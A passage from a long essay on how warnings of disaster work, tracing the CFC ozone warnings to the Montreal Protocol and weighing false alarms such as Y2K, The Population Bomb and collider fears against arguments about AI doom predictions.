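These experiments are only a rough guide to what a national warning will do. Well over half of the samples were university students, among whom the average effect was 0.34, compared with 0.14 in samples of the general public. That difference could be due to chance, but a campaign planner would be unwise to assume the higher figure. In about four fifths of the samples, researchers measured the effect within a day, whereas a campaign has to hold people's attention for months or years. Participants also had to sit through the message, and no one was running advertisements that contradicted it.

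The most important difference is in the kind of remedy. About 200 of the 248 samples concerned health, where people can usually take the recommended step themselves. Someone afraid of skin cancer can stay out of the sun, but only governments can negotiate a treaty to protect the ozone layer. For a danger that only governments can reduce, perceived efficacy also depends on whether people think officials will listen and other countries will cooperate. The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of those beliefs.

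They do support the modest prediction that a frightening warning will persuade more people if it comes with a believable remedy. Even a small average effect can matter in a large market, because a manufacturer will notice losing a tenth of its customers. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether persuading customers leads to an effective law.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they do not burn, are not poisonous and hardly react with anything. The British scientist James Lovelock had measured them accumulating in the air in the early 1970s and did not think them dangerous. Molina and Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would end up. Rain does not wash CFCs out and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine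 atoms, which attack ozone in a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, freeing the chlorine atom to start again. A single chlorine atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction locks it into a harmless compound.

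With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The problem is slow to correct because the gases last a long time. Even if emissions stay level, the amount in the atmosphere continues to rise, as a bath keeps filling when the tap runs faster than the drain.

### Spray cans, 1974–78

Molina and Rowland published their prediction in *Nature* in June 1974 and soon called publicly for an end to CFCs in spray cans. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, and the industry dismissed the idea as an untested theory.

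Spray cans used about half of the CFCs consumed in the United States, and they were easy to give up because pumps, sticks and roll-ons were already in the shops and other propellants were often cheaper. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports that Americans' demand for aerosol sprays fell by more than half. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its products. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues describe similar boycotts in Canada and Scandinavia in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, and say that substitutes had replaced CFCs in the boycotted products before governments banned or restricted sales. Stephen Andersen helped run the treaty's technical panel for many years and is not a neutral observer, but the order of events is undisputed.

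This response fits Witte's model well. The danger was personal, since anyone could get skin cancer, and customers could help reduce it by buying an alternative from the next shelf. However, sales figures don't measure how many customers were afraid. Some may have switched because the alternatives were cheaper or because companies had begun to advertise them.

The US government also moved quickly. Congress held hearings before the end of 1974, and a task force under President Ford called the gases "a legitimate cause for concern". According to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Congress dealt first with "nonessential" uses, for which substitutes existed, and left refrigerators and other difficult cases for later. Federal agencies banned CFC propellants in most spray cans from late 1978, with exceptions such as asthma inhalers. The ban cost manufacturers little because so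 many had already switched by then. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar rules, but most of Western Europe did not.

Andersen and colleagues show that worldwide emissions of ozone-depleting gases grew steadily until 1975 and then stayed roughly level until 1984. Consumers and the early bans therefore helped stop this growth, but the gases continued to accumulate. Producers also found new customers, especially electronics and aerospace companies that used CFC-113 as a cleaning solvent. Consumers could not avoid products made this way as easily as they could avoid hairspray.

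### The stall, 1979–85

Many Americans thought the ban had solved the problem, and the science seemed to become less alarming. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984, as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. Opponents of regulation in Congress used the 1982 report to argue that no more rules were needed. The Reagan administration shelved a proposal to limit other uses of CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, stopped most of its research into substitutes.

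Press coverage was also sparse. Pielke cites the UN's history of the issue, which found about 20 stories in the *New York Times* in 1982 and fewer than that in ten leading newspapers combined in any other year between 1977 and 1985. Attention faded while the gases were still accumulating. This was more reasonable than the neglect of nuclear arsenals in the 1970s, because the Academy's reports gave anyone who followed them good reason to relax.

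The earlier alarm had led Congress to amend the Clean Air Act in 1977. The amendments required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate anything it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger the public, even without scientific certainty. In 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the agency for failing to do so, and the settlement set deadlines for a decision in 1987. American companies then faced the prospect of strict rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors.

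International talks had produced little so far. In March 1985 a group of countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

### The hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. Shigeru Chubachi had reported low readings from a Japanese station the year before, but few people had noticed. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. NASA soon produced coloured maps of the whole region, and the loss became known as the ozone hole, although it is a large area of very thin ozone.

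No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. The explanation involves clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in compounds that do not attack ozone. These compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. The polar vortex keeps the cold air in place while this happens.

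On 16 September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it that day, and China and India stayed out for several years. Ratification became universal in 2009.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. That summer researchers were still debating whether chlorine, unusual air movements or solar activity was responsible. While the diplomats met, research aircraft were flying from southern Chile into the edge of the hole. They found that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose, which was close to conclusive, but NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates had set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. They relied instead on the older prediction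 that continued growth in CFCs would thin the ozone layer worldwide.

The treaty they signed was too weak to solve the problem. It required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by 1998, whereas the EPA had calculated that just keeping atmospheric levels steady would take an immediate cut of about 85%. If governments had stopped there, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising well into this century. But they had agreed to review the limits regularly, and they soon tightened them.

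| Agreement | CFCs in industrial countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 use by 1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers; ten more years for developing countries |
| London, 1990 | None by 2000 | Other chlorine compounds added; a fund to help developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None by 1996 | Methyl bromide and HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, added |
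| Kigali, 2016 | Already phased out | Cuts in HFCs, later substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate |

Most of the later benefit to the ozone layer came from the London and Copenhagen changes. By then scientists had settled the cause of the hole, and an international panel had reported in March 1988 that ozone was also thinning over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

### Why governments agreed

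The Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that ozone depletion became a public crisis because people with no scientific training could picture it as a hole in the Earth's protective shield that let dangerous rays through. Films and video games had already made that story familiar. In his view, the image gave people a sense of urgent personal danger that climate change did not, and this pushed politicians to act.

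The timing is a problem for this explanation. Shoppers gave up spray cans ten years before anyone had heard of a hole, and the American government had decided by November 1986 to seek deep cuts. Pielke adds that in a poll from the winter of 1987–88, Americans ranked ozone depletion 14th among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and just under half expressed serious concern about it. He concludes that governments can do a great deal about a problem even if it is not a top public priority.

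The poll found concern among nearly half the population, which is considerable, so it does not show that opinion was irrelevant. Opinion played a part in May 1987, when newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats, sunglasses and sun cream over a treaty. Hodel disputed the report, but the ridicule weakened the officials who wanted Reagan to retreat, and in June he approved a strong negotiating position. The public may have mattered mainly by making it harder to back down. Pielke cites similar evidence from a wider study by Paul Burstein, who found that opinion influenced Congress more when the public opposed a measure than when it supported one.

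The political scientist Peter Haas gave most of the credit for international ozone controls to what he called an epistemic community, a network of specialists who agree about the causes of a problem and what to do about it. Its members included atmospheric scientists and officials at NASA, the EPA and the UN Environment Programme. They wrote the assessments and briefed the delegations, and some served as delegates themselves. Haas found that countries supported controls more strongly where these experts had more access to decision-making.

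This fits the period from 1985 to 1987 well, when a few dozen officials did most of the work and the public was only occasionally involved. It fits Britain less well, because British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, yet their government was among the main opponents of strict limits until 1988. Karen Litfin, in her book *Ozone Discourses*, also objected that the science alone did not lead to any particular policy. The people who presented it had to choose what to emphasise, such as how chlorine would build up over a century rather than how little ozone had been lost so far.

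**DuPont and the substitutes.** Company interests help explain Britain's position, which the chemical producer ICI strongly influenced. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. According to Pielke, it identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Around the time of the Montreal talks, it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of a "billion-pound market". In a popular version of the story, DuPont engineered the treaty to sell its new products.

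DuPont's behaviour does not fit a long-term plan. It fought regulation for most of the decade after 1974, and it abandoned most of its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation receded. It supported international limits only in 1986, when new American rules looked likely. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a complete phase-out. Three weeks later, after the report on northern ozone losses, the company promised to stop making CFCs. The substitutes were much more expensive than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without a law. The prospect of a new market helps to explain why DuPont came to support the treaty, but that prospect depended on regulation.

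The economist Scott Barrett and, later, Sunstein argued that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because the United States had a strong interest in acting even if no other country did. Their main evidence is a 1988 EPA analysis.

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All parties follow the Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

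Most of the benefit came from preventing more than five million deaths from skin cancer, many of them among people not yet born. The estimate depends on the value economists place on a life and on forecasts that run into the 22nd century. But the benefits of the United States acting alone were about 65 times the costs, so action would have been worthwhile even if the estimates contained very large errors. White House economists had reached a similar view before the signing, which seems to have impressed officials who normally disliked regulation.

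Although acting alone was worthwhile for the United States, a treaty was still needed, partly because other countries' cuts would more than double the American benefit (see table). Barrett also stressed how the treaty changed the choices of countries with less to gain. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. From 1990 the fund paid the extra costs of developing countries that joined.

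This is the best explanation of why so many countries took part and kept their promises, but it explains the timing less well. Skin cancer was just as undesirable in 1982, when Washington was doing nothing, and the British and French were at risk too. Governments had to believe the forecasts before they could weigh the costs, so the explanation also has to include the experts.

In Pielke's account, each small step in ozone policy made the next step in technology more attractive, and vice versa. He rejects the common story in which science becomes certain, the public demands action, governments respond and industry then invents a solution. Congress could ban spray propellants because substitutes existed. The threat of wider controls gave companies a reason to look for more substitutes, and the first promising ones made wider controls less frightening. Litfin compared the process to the chicken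 and the egg.

Electronics companies had said that they could not do without the solvent CFC-113, and if not for the 1987 Montreal Protocol they would have had little reason to look for a replacement. Once they expected to lose CFC-113, engineers found that they could clean many circuit boards with water or a solvent made from orange peel, or redesign the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Some companies saved money by making these changes.

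Pielke's account is persuasive for the whole period from 1974 to the 1990s, partly because it is compatible with the other explanations, which also makes it hard to refute. It does not explain what starts the process, and in this case public fear seems to have done so. The response of shoppers and voters to the 1974 warning led to the first bans and to the law that environmentalists used in court ten years later. The evidence that fear led to the 1987 treaty is much weaker. Experts and officials, American interests and a company that could see a market for replacements probably mattered more.

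The remedy was still incomplete in 1987, when no one had a proven substitute for the CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Negotiators had good reason to expect one, and they did not need to be sure because the treaty began with a freeze and a partial cut. Governments and companies became more confident that the remedy would work as the treaty developed.

### What the treaty achieved

By November 2026 governments had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol. The figure covers only use that the treaty controls, not the gases made decades ago that still leak from old refrigerators and insulating foam.

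Newman, Oman and colleagues modeled a world without the Montreal Protocol, assuming that emissions of ozone-depleting gases would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, the world would have lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. The hole over Antarctica would have lasted all year, and a fair-skinned person in Washington could have burned after about five minutes in the summer sun. This is probably too pessimistic, because people would hardly have kept increasing CFC production for 60 years while the damage mounted. But because the gases last so long, a treaty signed in 2005, say, would have come too late to prevent severe losses.

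CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Andersen and colleagues cite estimates that the phase-out has already avoided 0.1–0.2°C of global warming and will have avoided 0.5–1.0°C by the middle of the century. The higher figures again assume that emissions would have grown rapidly without the treaty. This benefit was mostly a lucky by-product, since hardly anyone who stopped buying hairspray in 1975 was thinking about the climate.

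*Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the last complete UN assessment, found that chlorine and bromine from long-lived gases were still declining in the lower atmosphere. According to WMO, it projects that if countries keep to current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Its successor, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of the year.

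The weather can hide this slow improvement for a year or two. In 2025 the amount of missing ozone over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO. The 2026 hole was much bigger, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September. Paul Newman, who led the modelling study, estimates in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The treaty's effect on the hole's area is therefore still fairly modest, roughly 10% to 20% in a bad year, because most of the chlorine remains.

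Some emissions continue despite the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make foam. Emissions fell after the discovery and were close to the expected level by 2019.

A legal exemption may do more lasting harm. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape. The actual share is about 3.6%, and feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay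 ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The remedy is again fairly clear, since plants could leak less or use other materials, but few people have heard of the problem.

Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on a 2027–29 budget of $695 million for the fund for developing countries, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. They also discussed new stations to measure the gases in regions with few instruments, particularly in the Global South, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on how host countries would operate them. Another illegal source like the one in China could therefore take longer to find in one of those regions.

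## False alarms and averted disasters

A predicted disaster can fail to occur for several reasons, so its absence doesn't by itself show that the warning was wrong. By 2026 the ozone layer was slowly recovering, and someone who had never heard of the Montreal Protocol might conclude that Molina and Rowland had been wrong in 1974. People often judge warnings this way, then treat the ones that seem to have failed as a reason to dismiss the next.

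| | Was the danger real? | Why has there been no disaster? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | No | There was nothing to prevent | Saccharin, which the United States labelled as a cancer risk in 1977 |
| Averted disaster | Yes | People acted on the warning | The ozone layer |
| Near miss | Yes | Luck, or a last-minute decision | The Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962 |
| Pending danger | Yes, or nobody knows yet | It may still come | Nuclear war |

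In every row, the predicted disaster has not happened so far, so deciding which row a warning belongs in requires other evidence. Scientists may understand the mechanism well enough to work out what would have happened without action, as they do with CFCs. If some people took precautions and others did not, researchers can compare the results. Archives may show how close a disaster came. Without any such evidence, it is almost impossible to tell a false alarm from a real danger that passed by luck and left no trace. A single warning can also contain several claims that belong in different rows.

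### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate interest, ages or expiry dates. The larger fear was that chips built into lifts, power stations and other equipment would fail too. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cited estimates that 1% to 3% of these embedded systems would fail and that up to 25 billion chips were in use.

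Some things did go wrong. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* mentions satellites that were out of action for hours, and *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand column, mentions major problems in The Gambia. But nothing close to a general breakdown followed, even where people had done little to prevent one.

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) reports that Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999 and that the country repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and Western governments made plans to evacuate embassy staff from some countries there. Many of America's 23 million small businesses were also unprepared, but few of them reported serious trouble. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, thinks this shows that most of the money spent on repairs, perhaps $500 billion worldwide, was wasted.

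Quiggin also argues that organisations could have predicted how few critical systems would fail in 2000. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to publicise the bug, expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, partly because many accounting systems would reach the financial year 2000 early. It expected another 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% later that year, which meant about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, the best forecast for 2000 was also about zero. This argument is a little hasty, because many organisations had already repaired their critical systems, but some poorly prepared ones had also got through 1999.

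Defenders of the repairs question the comparison between countries. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, said that Pentagon analysts might have wrongly assumed that the rest of the world did business as Americans did. Latecomers could also use methods and corrected software that others had already paid for. Quiggin counters that computers were widespread in Italy and that less advanced countries tended to run older programs, which should have failed more often. He adds that if copying worked so well, Australia could have done it too, but this argument is weaker because someone had to develop the fixes first.

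The evidence from firms is thinner. Hoffman and King (2000), in *Execs back Y2K spending all the way*, report that a dozen executives and technology managers firmly denied that American companies had overspent. But people in their position would have found it hard to say otherwise, given that Wall Street alone had spent about $5 billion. Surveys taken before the new year are better evidence. More than 70% of companies said they had already had failures linked to the bug, almost none of which the public had noticed. The bug was therefore real, but firms could often repair the damage quickly once it appeared.

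Every highly computerised country, even Italy, repaired its critical systems, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without any repairs. The comparison mainly helps in judging whether the extra spending was useful. The repairs probably averted a good deal of trouble in banks, payrolls and government offices, but much of the additional checking was unnecessary, and the predicted collapse of civilisation was a false alarm.

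Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' fear of blame. A manager who proposed waiting for failures and then fixing them would save some money if all went well, but could face a lawsuit if a system broke down. A manager who checked everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Looking back later in *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that every side claimed victory, including his own, as he was one of the few Australian commentators who had doubted the danger in print beforehand.

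### *The Population Bomb*

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines in that decade killed a few million people in Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere. The world's population has grown from about 3.5 billion when the book appeared to more than eight billion now.

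Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, but food shortages were a real danger. India had needed huge shipments of American grain after the monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966. Its farmers then began planting new varieties of wheat with short, strong stems that could carry more grain, and the harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. India seems to have averted a disaster, but not because of Ehrlich's warning. Plant breeders had been working on the problem since the 1940s, and India had imported the new seed before he published. Earlier warnings of hunger did help, by persuading American foundations to pay for the research.

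Population fears also encouraged some harmful action. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many of them under pressure or by force. The government had its own reasons, and family planning in India predated Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, but Ehrlich had written that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise fathers of three or more children.

In 2009 Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked with him on *The Population Bomb*, wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been too much optimism. They had in effect moved the danger from the 1970s to the future. Environmental damage could still prove them partly right, but the disaster they forecast for the 1970s did not happen in that decade, so the forecast has to count as a failure.

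### Gene splicing and particle colliders

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, colleagues persuaded him to stop in case the bacteria escaped from the laboratory. In 1974 a committee led by Berg asked biologists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and they did.

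Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under strict rules. Experiments with highly pathogenic organisms or toxic genes remained forbidden. The National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding and relaxed many of them as the research proved safe. Paul Berg, one of the conference's organizers, said in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible when they had no data.

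This was a false alarm for ordinary experiments, since laboratories have done enormous numbers of them under looser rules without starting an epidemic. That record provides little evidence about the risks of the experiments the conference ruled out. The precaution did little harm, because it delayed some research by months and the rules were easy to loosen.

The fear that particle colliders would destroy the Earth is a clearer false alarm. In 1999 press reports suggested that a collider about to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, might create a black hole. Another worry was that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert all the matter it touched into more of itself. Brookhaven's director asked a group of physicists to investigate. They found that theory ruled out a disaster, and they added a check that relied much less on theory. Cosmic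 rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. This put the upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe somewhere between one in 100,000 and two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions.

Physicists at Europe's CERN laboratory used the frequency of exploding stars to calculate a limit of two in 100 million on the risk that the experiment would kill everyone, and they called this safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that with six billion people alive, that risk equals 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year. The figures he criticised were upper limits, and the true risk could have been zero. Still, he had a point that the physicists had not decided beforehand how much risk was acceptable.

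The Brookhaven collider opened in 2000, and CERN opened a more powerful one in 2008. We can call the fear of a collider disaster a false alarm because of the physics. The lack of a disaster since then adds little evidence of safety, because even if the risk had been one in 100,000, there would almost certainly have been no disaster.

### The argument from failed predictions

Cases like these support a common argument against new warnings.

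1. People have made many predictions that technology would bring catastrophe.
2. None of them came true.
3. The new prediction is of the same kind.
4. So the new prediction is probably false.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include a 1964 claim in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could end civilisation, and thinks they became the model for how people imagine other disasters. He adds that exaggerated fear leads to rules that stifle economies and hurt poorer people most.

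Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media, argued there in September 2026 that accounts of how AI would kill everyone are vague. When pressed for details, one engineer who had resigned over the danger mentioned a new virus or an attack on infrastructure. Bremmer thinks such crises could kill people without ending civilisation, and he wants regulation to prevent them. He also notes that AI companies gain from making their products sound all-powerful.

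In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor traces how the belief that technology will destroy civilisation spread. Railways, mass production and electric light transformed daily life from the 1860s, before the belief became popular. Intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. The belief took hold after the First World War, and people have since applied it to one technology after another. If it spreads for reasons unconnected with the evidence, its popularity is a poor guide to whether it is true. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction must still be evaluated separately.

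*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) recounts how Winston Churchill, H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane all wrote in the 1920s that new weapons might wipe out humanity. Harper, who studies the history of such fears, uses "panic" to mean acute pessimism, not flight. He objects to the certainty of doom, because people who think humanity is bound to destroy itself have no reason to try to prevent it. He does not say that today's dangers are imaginary.

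These are good reasons to start with low confidence in any prediction of doom, especially a vague one from someone who profits by it. How low depends on how many earlier predictions were comparable. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate when we know nothing about a series of similar cases except how they turned out. After *n* false predictions and no true ones, the next has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of being true. That chance is one in 22, or about 5%, after twenty comparable false predictions, and one in seven after five. A prediction can therefore be probably false and still describe a greater risk than anyone would accept when boarding a plane.

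### Bicycles beside bombs

Lists of failed predictions often mix very different fears, so they contain fewer comparable cases than they seem to. Bremmer mentions scribes who destroyed early printing presses to protect their jobs, and adults who worried about what radio and television would do to children. Some Victorian doctors thought that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad. These fears were mostly wrong, but they were not about the end of civilisation, so they are weak evidence about doomsday predictions.

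Some of the warnings on these lists were right. According to deapbluesea's summary in the Slashdot post *How Technology Might Avert an Apocalypse*, the writer Matt Ridley's 2012 list includes CFCs and acid rain alongside famine and swine flu. Lewis's list includes a pundit's warning from 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. He counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed seven million in three years, but that figure includes only officially reported deaths. The warning was roughly right, since the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, and other estimates are above 20 million.

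Doomsday warnings from the 1920s were partly right too. Churchill wondered in 1924 whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a town, and 21 years later a single bomb destroyed Hiroshima. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people. The predictions of extinction were wrong, but dismissing the warnings entirely would have been a bad mistake.

Action also removed some of the dangers, as with the ozone layer. Harper cites as an example the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, and notes that armies did not use gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. Each side expected the other to retaliate, and this probably mattered more than the treaty, which Italy had ratified before it used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s.

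If people prevented past disasters by taking warnings seriously, the absence of those disasters does not show that we can safely ignore the next warning. A sceptic may be right that disaster remains unlikely because people will presumably deal with the next danger too, but that is not an argument against taking precautions.

### A count of alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's study for the European Environment Agency is the most systematic attempt to check whether alleged false alarms were really false. They took most of their 88 cases from four books and articles, and compared each allegation with the conclusions of international scientific panels, national bodies or, where those were unavailable, the research literature.

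| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The count of four false alarms in 88 cases shows that critics of regulation were often wrong, but it does not measure how often warnings are false. The cases came from the critics' own lists of alleged false alarms, which leave out warnings that nobody disputed. The definition also excludes alarms that led to no regulation. The MMR scare is excluded for this reason, although it lowered vaccination rates in Britain and large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism. Under the broader definition used here, a warning of a danger that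 did not exist, the number would be higher than four.

Cox (2007) makes a more serious criticism in *Regulatory False Positives*. He argues that the original study labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. They also want governments to take more precautions, as did the agency's first volume on the subject, which contained only warnings that people had wrongly ignored. Their finding that false alarms are rare is therefore less secure than their finding that many of the accusations were mistaken.

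The swine flu alarm of 1976 proved false, but it began with sensible reasoning. In January twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19, and no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One scientific adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million people got the vaccine, some became seriously ill from it, and the epidemic never came. Storing the vaccine would have kept most of the protection and avoided the harm, though officials feared that distribution would then take too long.

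### Whether survivors could record a success

Another objection is that nobody could ever add a correct prediction of human extinction to the list, because no one would be left to record it. The same problem affects estimates of how often natural disasters happen, because we can find traces only of the ones that left someone to look for them.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this "observation selection" with a simple model. Suppose that a catastrophe had a probability *P* of happening in some past period, and that humans had a probability *Q* of existing today if it did. Among the possible histories that contain humans, the share with the catastrophe is:

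*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, the share is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Researchers who relied on the historical record would then underestimate the probability of the catastrophe by a factor of 5.5. If *Q* is zero, they would find no such catastrophe in the record, however likely it had been.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas challenged this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that our survival is itself evidence about the risk. If someone thinks it equally likely that a technology is harmless or that it had a 90% chance of killing everyone by now, people would survive in all the harmless cases and in a tenth of the deadly ones. Survivors should therefore put the chance that it is deadly at about 9%. They can learn from having escaped extinction even though they could not have observed it. An older illustration is a prisoner who survives a firing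 squad of fifty marksmen and reasonably suspects that they meant to miss.

Philosophers still disagree about this, but Thomas's side seems stronger if the question is what survivors should believe. Survival is some evidence of safety, though it may be weak, as it is for nuclear war.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of a catastrophe without relying on the Earth's survival as evidence. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* does this for natural events that destroy planets. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before they could be destroyed. The Earth formed rather late, which implies that planets like ours suffer such a catastrophe less than once in a billion years. The estimate also covers collider accidents, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally, but it doesn't cover technologies that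 have no natural counterpart.

Observation selection matters only for disasters that would leave no one to record them. Many people would have survived to report a famine in the 1970s or a general computer failure in 2000, so sceptics are entitled to count those predictions as failures.

### What makes two predictions alike

The fact that two predictions are both frightening is not enough to support the argument's third premise. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* compares modern hopes and fears about technology with religious beliefs about the end of the world. It finds similar biases in both, such as fatalism and overestimating or underestimating the risk. But these biases don't determine whether a danger exists, since someone who looks forward to the apocalypse could still be right about an asteroid threat.

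It is more useful to compare warnings by whether they describe a mechanism, whether anyone can test them, and what the people who know the subject best think. Physicists could calculate the risk from colliders and agreed it was negligible. Programmers could see the date error in their own code, but many of those who advised on its consequences were selling repairs. Ehrlich made forecasts about farming, but his expertise was in butterflies. The biologists of 1974 knew their field better than anyone and had nothing to gain from a moratorium, but they could not calculate the risk.

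The fear of AI has most in common with the fear of recombinant DNA on these points. AI Impacts notes that many of the people giving the warning work on the technology, and that they have no agreed method for calculating the risk. But AI companies have a commercial interest, which was largely missing from the DNA debate, and Bremmer is right that this is a reason to discount what they say. It is a weaker reason to discount researchers who have left those companies. The resemblance does not show that AI will also turn out to be safe, because recombinant DNA is only one case.

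### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Even a sensible warning system will produce many false alarms. If a disaster would cost a hundred times as much as the precaution against it, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. Warnings issued at that threshold could be wrong 99 times out of 100. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low for this reason, and that operators may then stop trusting the alarms, a problem researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

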